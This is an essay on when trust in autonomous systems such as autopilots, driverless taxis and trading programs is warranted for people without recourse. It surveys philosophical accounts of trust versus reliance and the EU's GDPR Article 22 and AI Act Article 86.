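# Warranted trust in autonomous systems when the people affected have no recourse

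## Reliance, trust and recourse

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person approving each step. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, driverless taxis carry passengers through traffic in some cities, and trading programs send many of the orders that reach stock exchanges. All of these can harm people who do not operate them. Many of those people never agreed to depend on such a system, and if it harms them, they may get no explanation and have nobody to appeal to. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what would justify trust in that position, and some doubt that "trust" is the right word for any attitude towards a machine.

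### Three people who depend on a machine

A passenger on a night flight depends on an autopilot that holds the aircraft's heading, height and speed. She also depends on the pilots who watch it, the mechanics who serviced its sensors, the manufacturer, and the authority that certified the design. She can know a fair amount about flying in general, since accident figures and investigators' reports are public. But she knows almost nothing about her own flight, not even whether the autopilot is on. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, she has to rely on the pilots to disconnect it. Afterwards, she or her family can read the accident report and claim money from the airline.

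A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing as a driverless taxi approaches depends on its sensors to detect her, its software to predict where she is going, and its brakes to stop the car. She has not bought a ride or accepted any terms of service. She might look for a nod from a human driver, but she cannot check whether the software has detected her. If the car does not slow down, she can jump back only if she notices in time, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres every second.

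The saver's dependence is harder to see. He pays each month into a pension fund whose manager buys and sells shares in a market where programs post and withdraw offers within thousandths of a second. Some of those programs belong to firms he has never heard of, and the programs help set the prices at which his fund trades. He sees only a balance, once or twice a year. If a faulty program drives prices down for ten minutes and the fund sells during the fall, the loss is spread over thousands of savers and isn't shown separately in the annual return. He can move his money to another fund, but that fund will trade in the same market. An exchange sometimes cancels trades at plainly wrong prices, but a saver has no standing to ask for this.

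### Reliance, trust and warrant

All three rely on a machine. Reliance is acting on the assumption that a person or thing will do something, whatever one feels about it. The pedestrian relies on the taxi when she steps off the kerb assuming it will stop, even if it frightens her.

Trust is reliance plus some further attitude, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) call an "extra factor" in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature. This attitude is easiest to see in how people react to failure. A friend who gives away a secret has betrayed us, and we can fairly demand an apology, whereas a light bulb that burns out has only stopped working. Philosophers dispute what this attitude is and whether we can hold it toward a machine.

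Trust is also specific to a task. Durán and Pozzi point out that one can trust a physician with a prescription but not with a car repair. Likewise, a pedestrian might have good reason to trust a driverless taxi to stop for an adult at a marked crossing at noon, but no reason to trust the same taxi to stop for a child who has fallen in the road in heavy rain.

Trustworthiness is what makes trust in a person, institution or system fitting. People can trust someone who lacks it, as in Durán and Pozzi's example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients did not know this, so they very likely took her for a competent doctor. People can also withhold trust from someone who deserves it, for instance out of prejudice about their race or gender.

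Trust is warranted when it rests on good grounds for thinking its object trustworthy, rather than on habit, appearance or lack of choice. Whether it was warranted does not depend on how things turn out. Suppose Ana and Ben cross in front of the same model of taxi on different days. Ana has read an independent review of the system's testing and a long record of crossings without injury, and has checked that both cover streets like hers. Her trust is warranted, even though a bracket holding one of the sensors cracks that morning and the car hits her. Ben crosses because the car looks expensive. It stops, but his trust is unwarranted, and if he keeps judging cars by their paintwork, he may be hit another time. Some of Alemi's patients probably had good grounds for trusting a person who did not deserve it, since a post in a clinic is normally decent evidence of a medical degree.

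The words "lack of choice" in that definition are important here. Millions of people board aircraft, cross streets and pay into pensions. This is good evidence that they rely on autonomous systems, weak evidence that they trust them, and no evidence that the trust is warranted.

Opacity makes it harder to find good grounds for trust. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow or check its steps from input to output, so it can be opaque to some people and not others. An engineer may be able to work through an autopilot's control rules line by line while a passenger cannot. A trading firm's staff may understand a program that the firm keeps secret from everyone else. When software has learned its behaviour from data, even its makers may be unable to trace why a given input led to a given output. Anyone to whom a system is opaque needs grounds other than their own inspection, such as its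 operating record or the word of people who have examined it.

### What an affected person can do

Recourse is a dependable way for an affected person to get a harmful outcome stopped, reviewed or reversed. Suppose a bank's scoring program turns down a loan application. The applicant could have withdrawn before the decision or gone to a bank that uses no such program. Now she can ask for the reasons and discover that the program used an old salary figure. The bank can correct the figure and grant the loan a week late. If she lost a house because of the delay, she might seek compensation.

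An affected person's options address harm in different ways. Refusing beforehand or stopping the process prevents the harm, while a reversal undoes it. An explanation does neither, but it can lead to other remedies. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, says in a manual for businesses that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. Compensation pays for the harm without undoing it, and people disagree about whether it can replace the other options.

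For the passenger, the pedestrian and the saver, every form of recourse short of compensation tends to fail. They cannot stop the system themselves because it acts too quickly. By the time the pedestrian understands that the taxi is not braking, it may have reached her, and a trading program can send many orders in the time it takes a person to read one price. Only someone else, such as a pilot, or another machine, such as an automatic trading halt, might be able to step in soon enough.

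A tribunal cannot reverse physical harm. Even if it ruled for the pedestrian, her leg would still be broken. An exchange, however, can in principle undo the saver's trades, because they are entries in a ledger.

To ask for reasons, a person needs a decision or event to ask about. The bank issued a single refusal, with a name and a date on it. The taxi's software continuously issues steering and braking commands, none of them addressed to the pedestrian, and an accident may result from a command it didn't issue. Investigators can often reconstruct the sequence from the car's logs, but they do so to establish the cause of an accident, and she may be unable to make them investigate. The saver may be unable to identify any single event, since the combined orders of many firms can produce a bad price.

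Finally, refusal requires some relationship with the operator. The passenger can decline to buy a ticket and the saver can change funds, though other airlines also use autopilots. The pedestrian has no dealings with the taxi company to break off, so she can refuse its cars only by avoiding the streets where they drive.

### Legal rights to explanation and review

European law contains two rights that might help, both written for decisions about individuals. One is in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide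 from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Each exception requires safeguards. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, Article 22 requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to state their view, and a way to contest the decision.

For the loan applicant, that comes close to a full appeal. The regulation was written with people like her in mind, since its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. The passenger and the saver fall outside it, because neither the autopilot nor the trading program uses data about them to make decisions about them.

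Article 22 applies less clearly to the pedestrian. The taxi's cameras capture her image, no human takes part, and a failure to brake could affect her very seriously. A lawyer might argue that this is enough, but pedestrians have neither consented nor signed a contract, so if every braking command were a decision under Article 22, driverless cars would be unlawful wherever no statute authorised them with suitable safeguards. Even if she won, a human would review the decision only weeks after the collision. Britain has since rewritten its own version of the rule. Under the new text, *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, the test is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which also assumes that a decision was made.

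Article 22 of the EU text may change. The European Commission's proposed "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have altered it. An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states sit, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had settled its position on 21 October 2026. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. Article 22 remains unchanged until those negotiations produce a new law.

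The other right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, is only a right to an explanation. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the person or body using the system. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first.

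*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered by Annex III. Article 86 excludes one entry in the annex, point 2, on critical infrastructure. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that this entry covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights. The Commission treats such systems as high-risk because a malfunction "could put people's lives and health at risk". Yet someone injured at a junction because the lights changed wrongly cannot use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. The exception has some logic, since such a component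 controls equipment and seldom decides anything about a particular person, but it removes that right where strangers risk physical harm.

Driverless taxis and airliners fall outside Article 86 for a different reason. Section B of the AI Act's Annex I lists the EU's laws on motor vehicles and civil aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves only a handful of the Act's articles applicable to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B, and Article 86 is not one of them. Annex III does not list trading programs. Its financial entries concern individuals' creditworthiness and the pricing of their life and health insurance.

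Even the people Article 86 covers may have to wait. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the July amendments kept that date except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no separate date, so on the face of the text it already applies. But the European Union postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear what anyone can claim under it in the meantime. Operators of high-risk systems already in service when those rules start to apply generally stay outside the Act until the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

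### Five views

If the people affected cannot appeal, their trust needs some other warrant, or else it has none. Five views compete over which.

- Machines can only be relied on, and trust proper belongs to the people and institutions that build, run and supervise them.
- A machine can itself deserve trust, provided that it is fit to meet the expectations people place on it when they leave a task to its discretion.
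- Proven reliability is enough, so a system that very seldom fails under stated conditions merits trust even if nobody can explain how it works.
- Trust needs a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and independent reviewers must have tested that argument.
- Trust is not warranted without recourse, however rarely the system fails, because the people it can harm have no dependable way to get a harmful outcome stopped, reviewed or reversed.

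## The view that machines can only be relied on

Many philosophers of trust regard trusting a machine as a category mistake, which means applying a term to the wrong kind of thing, like calling a number heavy. They accept that people feel something like trust towards machines and that some machines are very dependable, but claim that trust is never a fitting attitude towards an autopilot or a taxi's software. Their argument has four steps.

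1. To trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it, with an extra factor added.
2. That factor makes sense only towards something that can bear us goodwill, take on a commitment, or respond to the fact that we are counting on it.
3. Machines can do none of these things.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot properly trust them.

Philosophers disagree about which of the capacities in the second step matters. The argument doesn't require settling this if machines lack all of them. It fails if the extra factor is something a machine can have, as defenders of trust in machines maintain.

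### What trust adds to reliance

Goodwill was the first proposed difference between trust and reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier imagines a shop where someone has injected poison into the food. Customers may keep relying on the shop because they have nowhere else to buy food. They count on security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers because they have lost confidence in other people's goodwill. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. She also drew the contrast between betrayal and disappointment. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

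Baier counts pilots among the strangers to whom we hand over our bodily safety with hardly a thought. On her account, passengers can trust a pilot but not an autopilot, because a pilot can care whether they live, while an autopilot has no attitude towards them.

Richard Holton objected, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), that relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim being kind enough to lend money to a stranger, but he doesn't trust her, and he would have no grounds to feel betrayed if she refused. Holton argued that to trust someone is to rely on them while taking what he called the participant stance, an idea he took from P. F. Strawson. We take this stance when we treat people as responsible for what they do and are ready to resent them or be grateful to them.

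Holton's account places the difference between trust and reliance in the person who trusts, so the conclusion that machines can only be relied on follows less directly. People get angry at printers, and a frightened passenger could resent an autopilot. To reach the conclusion, one has to add that resentment is out of place towards a thing that cannot answer for what it did.

Katherine Hawley replaced the requirement of goodwill with one of commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her 2014 example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on the colleague, but has no complaint if one day there are none. If the two regularly eat together, and the colleague has described tomorrow's lunch to an eager listener, the colleague owes an apology for turning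 up with nothing. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that such a commitment can be implicit. A best friend may never have promised to help in hard times, yet still betray us by staying away. A shelf that drops a vase has broken no commitment, because it never had one. Of the four accounts, Hawley's is the easiest to apply to strangers because it doesn't require warmth. A taxi company that sends cars onto public streets has arguably committed itself to stopping them at crossings, even if its directors never think about pedestrians.

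Karen Jones began by asking why anyone needs a concept of trust as well as one of reliance. We depend on both rivers and people, and we can make a river less dangerous by building embankments, but people, unlike rivers, can take into account that we are counting on them. Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* bases its definition of trustworthiness on that ability. A person is trustworthy towards someone in some domain if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that he is counting on her as a compelling reason to act, one that other considerations don't easily outweigh.

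Jones allows several motives behind this, including friendship and professional conscience, but rules out fear. Someone who keeps her word only because she fears punishment is responding to the threat, and would stop if it disappeared. Jones rules out self-interest for the same reason, using a case from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which the merchant Trifonov and an army officer make money together out of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that any arrangement existed.

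### Applying the accounts to machines

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines asking for trustworthiness in AI technology itself, as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, rejects the demand for trustworthiness in the technology itself. He divides trust into five components and finds three of them in AI. People can be confident in a driverless car, the car can be competent, and people are vulnerable to it, including those who never chose to hand it a task. He argues that AI lacks the other two components because it cannot betray anyone and has no motive of the right kind. It feels nothing, so it cannot act out of goodwill, and nobody can fairly blame it, so it cannot have a commitment in the moral sense.

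Some theorists define trust as a rational prediction that someone will do what is expected of them, and AI can satisfy that definition. Ryan replies that such prediction is only reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can accurately predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they would still be wrong to trust him.

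Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, also distinguishes trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan relies on her doing it again. Brendan, who is chronically ill, relies on the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley adds that trust places an obligation on a clinician, and that a diagnostic program cannot bear one. If the program missed a disease and the patient died, people would hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

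In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) follows Jones in arguing that the function of trust is to help people cope with depending on one another, and that it can do so only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. He gives everyday examples in a blog post, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Trusting a friend with a secret gives the friend an extra reason to keep it, but expecting a car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown, and YouTube's recommendations don't improve because a viewer trusts them.

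That fits autopilots and trading programs well. A chatbot is a harder case, since telling it how much depends on an answer can change the answer. Although the taxi seems to respond to the pedestrian when it slows down for her, its software responds to her position and speed, and would brake in the same way for a runaway pram. But if its designers also had it estimate from her gaze whether she expected the car to stop, its behaviour would vary with her expectation, and Al would have to explain why that isn't responsiveness. The best available answer is probably the one Jones gives about fear, which here would be that the software uses her expectation as a marker for the risk of a collision and does not treat it as a reason.

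People who hold this view also disagree about what can be trusted. Ryan groups a dog that tears up a couch with a lift that is out of order, because both can disappoint us but not betray us. Al thinks a dog can be trustworthy if it responds to the trust people put in it. If he is right, something can be trustworthy without being able to make a promise or deserve moral blame, and the case against machines depends on what particular machines can do. Ryan and Al both limit their conclusions to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Jones wrote in 1996, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that we can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". Some of these arguments therefore don't show that trusting a machine will always be a "category mistake".

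One objection is that many people say they trust their satnav and seem to mean it. Mark Coeckelbergh calls such attitudes "quasi-trust", and thinks they can arise because a machine appears to us as something like another person. Ryan answers that this trust is misplaced. Jones says that trust fits trustworthy people in the way that fear fits dangerous things. Someone afraid of a harmless spider is really afraid, and a driver can likewise really trust a satnav that isn't a fitting object of trust.

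### Who answers for a failure

Hawley writes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017) that if a tent leaks, we should not resent the tent, though we might resent the person who promised to mend it. Critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" fear that it encourages people to resent the machine. If a taxi hits a pedestrian and the public blames the car, they are blaming something that can neither apologise nor pay compensation. Ryan and Hatherley both suggest speaking of "reliable AI" instead. Al adds the practical reason that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change its next route, whereas blaming developers can change what they do.

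Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, no person controls it well enough to be fairly held to account for its actions. Ryan finds this absurd in the case of a car whose decision-making system is at fault, because the manufacturer chose to sell the car and any firm has a duty to keep its products from harming people. Ryan accepts that this duty may make firms slower to release new systems. In *AI vs “AI”*, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt mock two excuses that makers might offer after a crash, that the driver should have been paying attention and that the system has learned so much since it was built that its makers no longer control it.

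The worry is reasonable, but Ryan's evidence for it is thin. His one example from industry is evidence against it, since he reports that makers of self-driving vehicles were acknowledging responsibility for harm during testing. Calling a machine trustworthy also does not logically excuse anyone. A town can call its bridge trustworthy for 40 years and still sue the engineers if it collapses. The wording probably matters most where responsibility is already unclear, such as when a carmaker, a software supplier and a taxi operator each blame the others.

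On this view, trust should go to the people and institutions behind the machine. Ryan describes an eBay user who relies on the website to work and trusts the company to protect her from scams. Likewise, a passenger relies on the autopilot and can trust the pilots, the mechanics and the authority that certified the design. She then has more to find out, because she can't infer from the mechanics' care that the authority examined the software.

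Ryan quotes Onora O'Neill's observation in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common. The aim is therefore for people's trust in these institutions to be well placed, which does not always mean trusting them more. An advertising campaign that made the public feel at ease with driverless taxis would increase trust without giving anyone better grounds for it. A pedestrian who stopped trusting a careless operator would have improved her position. Whether makers and regulators have earned her trust is a factual question, separate from whether she trusts them.

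### Warrant, or only a word

An engineer could accept this view and work as before. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), the most common notion of trust in technical fields is that we should trust a system if a technical evaluation shows that it reliably does what its designers built it to do. An engineer who holds this notion can replace "trust" with "reliance" and run the same tests, but a pedestrian still has to decide whether to step off the kerb.

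The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust well-grounded when the trusted person is trustworthy. If no machine can be trustworthy, trust in a machine is never well-grounded. But this conclusion applies equally to a driverless taxi with ten years of careful testing behind it and to one with faulty brakes, so it leaves out the difference that a pedestrian most needs to know about.

Defenders of the view can reply that the distinction changes what counts as evidence. Two taxi companies could have identical safety records but different reasons for programming their cars to give pedestrians plenty of room. One does it because the regulator fines it otherwise, the other because its engineers think people on foot are counting on them. If the government cuts the regulator's budget, only the second company has a reason to keep its settings. A pedestrian who knew only the safety records would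 lack this evidence about how safe she will be next year.

This is the best case for thinking that the view is relevant to warrant, and it shows that good grounds should include facts about the people who run a system. It doesn't show that those facts must concern goodwill or conscience. Heavy fines that a government enforces for decades may protect a pedestrian better than the good intentions of engineers who might leave next month. An engineer could treat the regulator's budget as one of the conditions under which the system is reliable, without mentioning trust.

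Another reply is that the choice of word can matter. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the dispute as conceptual engineering, which asks what concept of trust we ought to have, given what we need it for. The paper lists several purposes for the concept, including distinguishing trust from reliance and tracking people's emotional responses. Al's argument from the function of trust takes the same approach. If the word affects whom people blame and whom they ask for redress, there are practical reasons to use it carefully, though those reasons don't show how safe a particular taxi is.

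### Trusting a firm one has never heard of

The pedestrian can trust whoever runs the taxi in front of her without knowing who that is, just as a passenger can trust the pilot without knowing the pilot's name. People trust strangers all the time. Baier, for example, describes walking into lonely library stacks, glancing at the few people there and trusting them to leave her alone. On Hawley's account, the pedestrian has to believe that the operator, whoever it is, has a commitment to stop for her. Jones's definition depends on how the operator would respond if she counted on it, which doesn't require the two to have met.

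She also needs grounds for this attitude, and she may get them indirectly. If she has good reason to believe that the city licenses only careful operators, she has some reason to trust an operator she cannot name. Her trust in the operator is then only as warranted as her trust in the licensing authority.

Baier suggests that proper trust also requires the trusted party to have had some chance to accept or refuse it. A company that applied to run cars on public streets has had that chance. But this condition protects the trusted party, and the pedestrian never had a comparable chance to refuse to depend on the company.

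It is less clear that a firm can be trusted, rather than only relied on. In the 1996 passage, Jones counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Hawley reports that Baier thought her own account could not easily cover organisations. Hawley argues that we would lose little by giving up the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability for groups, though she leaves open whether some groups can be trustworthy in the full sense. If she is right, the advice to trust the company instead of the car loses much of its point, because the pedestrian may only be relying on the company, as they would on the car.

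Ryan can answer that this doesn't help the machine. Either organisations can properly be trusted, or trusting them just means trusting the people inside them, and software is excluded in both cases. Clark (2024) defends the first option in a doctoral thesis, arguing that organisations can recognise that others rely on them, reason about the resulting obligations and act on those obligations. Al leans towards the second, writing that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust cannot be trustworthy, even if its care is perfect. That is consistent, but most patients would gladly accept the perfect care, and people with no recourse have even more reason to put the outcome first.

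The view is least useful to the saver. Jones uses share trading as an example of dependence without trust, because each trader tries to predict what the others will do and none of them responds to the fact that others depend on the result. The trading firms have made no commitment to the saver and don't know that he exists. He can trust his fund manager to choose investments carefully, and perhaps the exchange to run an orderly market. He can only rely on the trading firms, and the argument that separates trust from reliance does not help him judge when that is reasonable.

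## The view that a machine can itself deserve trust

Defenders of trust in machines accept that trust is more than reliance, but deny that it has to involve goodwill, commitment or responsiveness. Nickel's proposal is the closest to trust between people. As *Making Trust Safe for AI?* describes it, we trust something when we give it discretion over a matter we value, expecting that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. A hospital that lets a diagnostic program sort its scans trusts the program in this sense. If the program fails, the hospital blames the designers. Nickel can therefore agree with Ryan and Hatherley about who is responsible for a failure, while disagreeing about what the hospital trusted.

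A pedestrian needs to know when trust in a machine is warranted, not only whether the word "trust" applies. Other defenders of the view say more about this.

### Trusting a system to keep a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) adapts Hawley's idea of commitment so that it applies to machines. In the paper, a "contract" is anything useful that a system is supposed to do in a given context, such as stopping for pedestrians at marked crossings in daylight. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to its actions.

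Under the vulnerability condition, trust requires perceived risk. The person must think a bad outcome is possible and care whether it happens. Someone who tries out a program on questions she can already answer does not depend on it, so a survey of how much she "trusts" it doesn't measure trust.

Stating the contract also changes what a person needs to know. Suppose a credit-scoring program is right half the time, and most of its mistakes concern one group of applicants. A loan officer who knows which group can trust the program with the others, but she could not identify that group from the program's overall accuracy alone.

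Jacovi and colleagues oddly restrict the word "trust" to cases where people attribute intentions to the machine, and otherwise speak of reliance. A passenger who thinks of the autopilot as a kind of colleague would then trust it, while her neighbour, who thinks of it as a set of control rules, would only rely on it, even if both expected the same performance. The rest of the account works without this restriction.

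### When trustworthiness causes the trust

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a person's trust could change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping its contract.

Their example is a program with an attractive screen design. A company with a large budget can afford both a good design and a good model, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the program because of its design would trust it just as much if the company secretly switched to a worse model, so his trust is unwarranted even if the current model is excellent and never fails.

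The test suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, then handicap it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure people's trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues admit that methods for checking this are underdeveloped.

This meaning of "warranted" is narrower than the usual one in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. Ana, the pedestrian hit by a taxi with a cracked sensor bracket, had good grounds for her trust because she had read a careful review beforehand. But that taxi could not keep its contract, so its trustworthiness cannot have caused her trust, and on the causal definition her trust was unwarranted.

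In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat justification and causation as separate requirements. They imagine a doctor who stops checking a program's results because a new feature shows him summary statistics about its training data. They count his trust as warranted in the causal sense, but the statistics don't justify leaving the results unchecked.

### Judging a machine by its reasoning or its behaviour

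Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust intrinsic when it comes from a system's reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her diagnosis because he thinks doctors should reason that way. A person gains intrinsic trust in a program if he understands how it actually reaches its outputs and the process matches his idea of good reasoning. It isn't enough for the program to be simple. A layman may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer drug, but that gives him no reason to trust it if he has no idea how anyone should make that choice.

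Trust is extrinsic when it comes from a system's behaviour, like a patient's trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be the opinion of experts who have examined the system, data from its real use, or its results on test cases.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", because a system's behaviour shows only how it handled past cases. Suppose a driverless taxi stopped for all 10,000 pedestrians in a trial. A pedestrian now stepping off the kerb was not in that trial, so to conclude that the taxi will stop for her, she has to assume that the trial covered streets and weather like hers, that the examiners recorded the results correctly, that they counted only stops made in time, and that conditions have not changed much since. If they ran the trial in dry daylight and she is crossing in sleet, the trial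 gives her little reason to think the taxi is excellent, even if it is. Extrinsic trust therefore requires both a system capable of keeping the contract and an evaluation that only a capable system could pass.

Because the systems are opaque to them, people without recourse depend almost entirely on extrinsic trust, which is based on evaluations of a system's behavior. They seldom evaluate the systems themselves, so they also depend on whoever did.

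### Three calm passengers

Clara, David and Elif are on the same flight and equally calm about the autopilot. Its contract is to hold the aircraft's heading, height and speed, and to hand control back to the pilots in good time if it cannot.

Clara is calm because the seats are new and the cabin is well finished. If a bad software update made the autopilot push the nose down on one flight in every thousand, the cabin would look the same and Clara would be just as calm, so her trust is unwarranted. Airlines that spend money on cabins may also spend more on maintenance, which would make the cabin weak evidence about the airline, but her calm still would not respond to a fault in the autopilot.

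David is calm because he has read the published accident rates for this type of aircraft over the past ten years. If its autopilot had been pushing planes' noses down all that time, the rates would probably have been higher and he would have been less calm. His trust passes the test, with some qualifications. If the airline installed the bad update this morning, the published rates cannot reflect it, and his calm about tonight's flight is as unresponsive as Clara's.

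Accident rates also describe whole flights. If the pilots corrected every dive in time, the rate would hardly change, so David's figures support trust in the autopilot and pilots together more than in the autopilot alone. Ferrario and Loi think the public often trusts such a pair, which they call an "AI-user dyad". They point out the apparent paradox that, to trust the pair, the public must be able to trust the user not to trust the machine completely.

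Elif has seen no figures, but she is calm because the aviation authority certified the autopilot. Her trust is warranted if the authority would refuse or withdraw its certificate for a worse autopilot, and if she would hear about it. Her trust may then even respond faster than David's, since an authority can ground an aircraft type before anyone dies. If the authority approves whatever manufacturers send it, her trust is unwarranted, even though she feels and believes the same things. She may be unable to tell which kind of authority certified the autopilot.

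Jacovi and colleagues support only part of this verdict. They accept that expert opinion can give other people extrinsic trust "by proxy", which fits an authority that has tested the autopilot. But they treat whether the expert is trustworthy as a matter of trust between people, which their definition does not cover. They call the question of warrant "ill-defined" when someone trusts a system because she trusts its developer. If Elif relies on the authority's findings about this autopilot, the causal test applies to her beliefs about the autopilot. If she simply trusts the authority, judging whether her trust is warranted requires an account of trust in institutions. Most passengers are probably more like Elif than David, so the causal test does not fully settle a very common case.

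### Matching trust to capability

Even David's trust could be too strong. If news of a doubled accident rate made him only slightly less calm, the aircraft's performance would still be affecting his trust, but the amount of trust would be wrong. Ferrario and Loi point out more generally that a causal link does not justify any particular level of trust.

Engineers have a standard for how much people should trust a machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, hold that trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. They care about trust because it guides how far people rely on automation when it is too complex to understand completely or when the situation is one that nobody anticipated. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation in conditions that violate its critical assumptions. In 1995, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty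 kept following a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, trace the idea of calibration to work by Muir in 1987.

Suppose an autopilot works well in smooth air but needs the pilots' help in one of every twenty episodes of severe turbulence. A pilot with calibrated trust would relax in smooth air and watch the instruments closely in severe turbulence. He would be wrong to relax for the whole flight, or to tire himself out by watching closely the whole time.

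Calibrated trust can still be unwarranted in the causal sense. Clara's calm might happen to match the autopilot's reliability, but she would be just as calm after a bad update, and would then be overconfident. Good trust in a machine needs the right cause as well as the right level.

### Deciding what the machine should do

A taxi company could write a contract with terms so modest that its cars always met them, or state the terms as an average that hides who bears the failures. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) note that some programs for detecting skin cancer have performed significantly worse on dark skin. They argue that trustworthiness should cover fairness and respect for people's autonomy as well as accuracy.

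In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) look for a standard of trustworthiness that designers cannot simply choose. They imagine a cancer-detection program whose design prevents it from recognising the simplest tumours. The program does everything its design requires, but it is plainly less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours.

On Simion and Kelp's account, being trustworthy means having a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions, so it can be trustworthy without having a mind. Some functions come from what the designers intended, and others, which Simion and Kelp call etiological, come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting through both design and history.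 If a machine's design conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority. Cancer-detection programs stay in use partly because programs of that kind find tumours, so one that misses simple tumours falls short of its obligations even if it follows its design perfectly.

Which obligations count depends on the conversation and the interests of the people having it. A hospital's patients and its managers may mean different things when they call a doctor trustworthy. Similarly, a driverless taxi might be trustworthy by the standards of a rider who wants to get to the station on time, but not by those of a pedestrian.

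Simion and Kelp use the same idea to decide when a machine should be explainable. A credit-scoring program plausibly should be, because someone whose mortgage application is rejected needs to know why in order to improve her score. A diagnostic program need not be explainable to patients, because they would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much it was explained.

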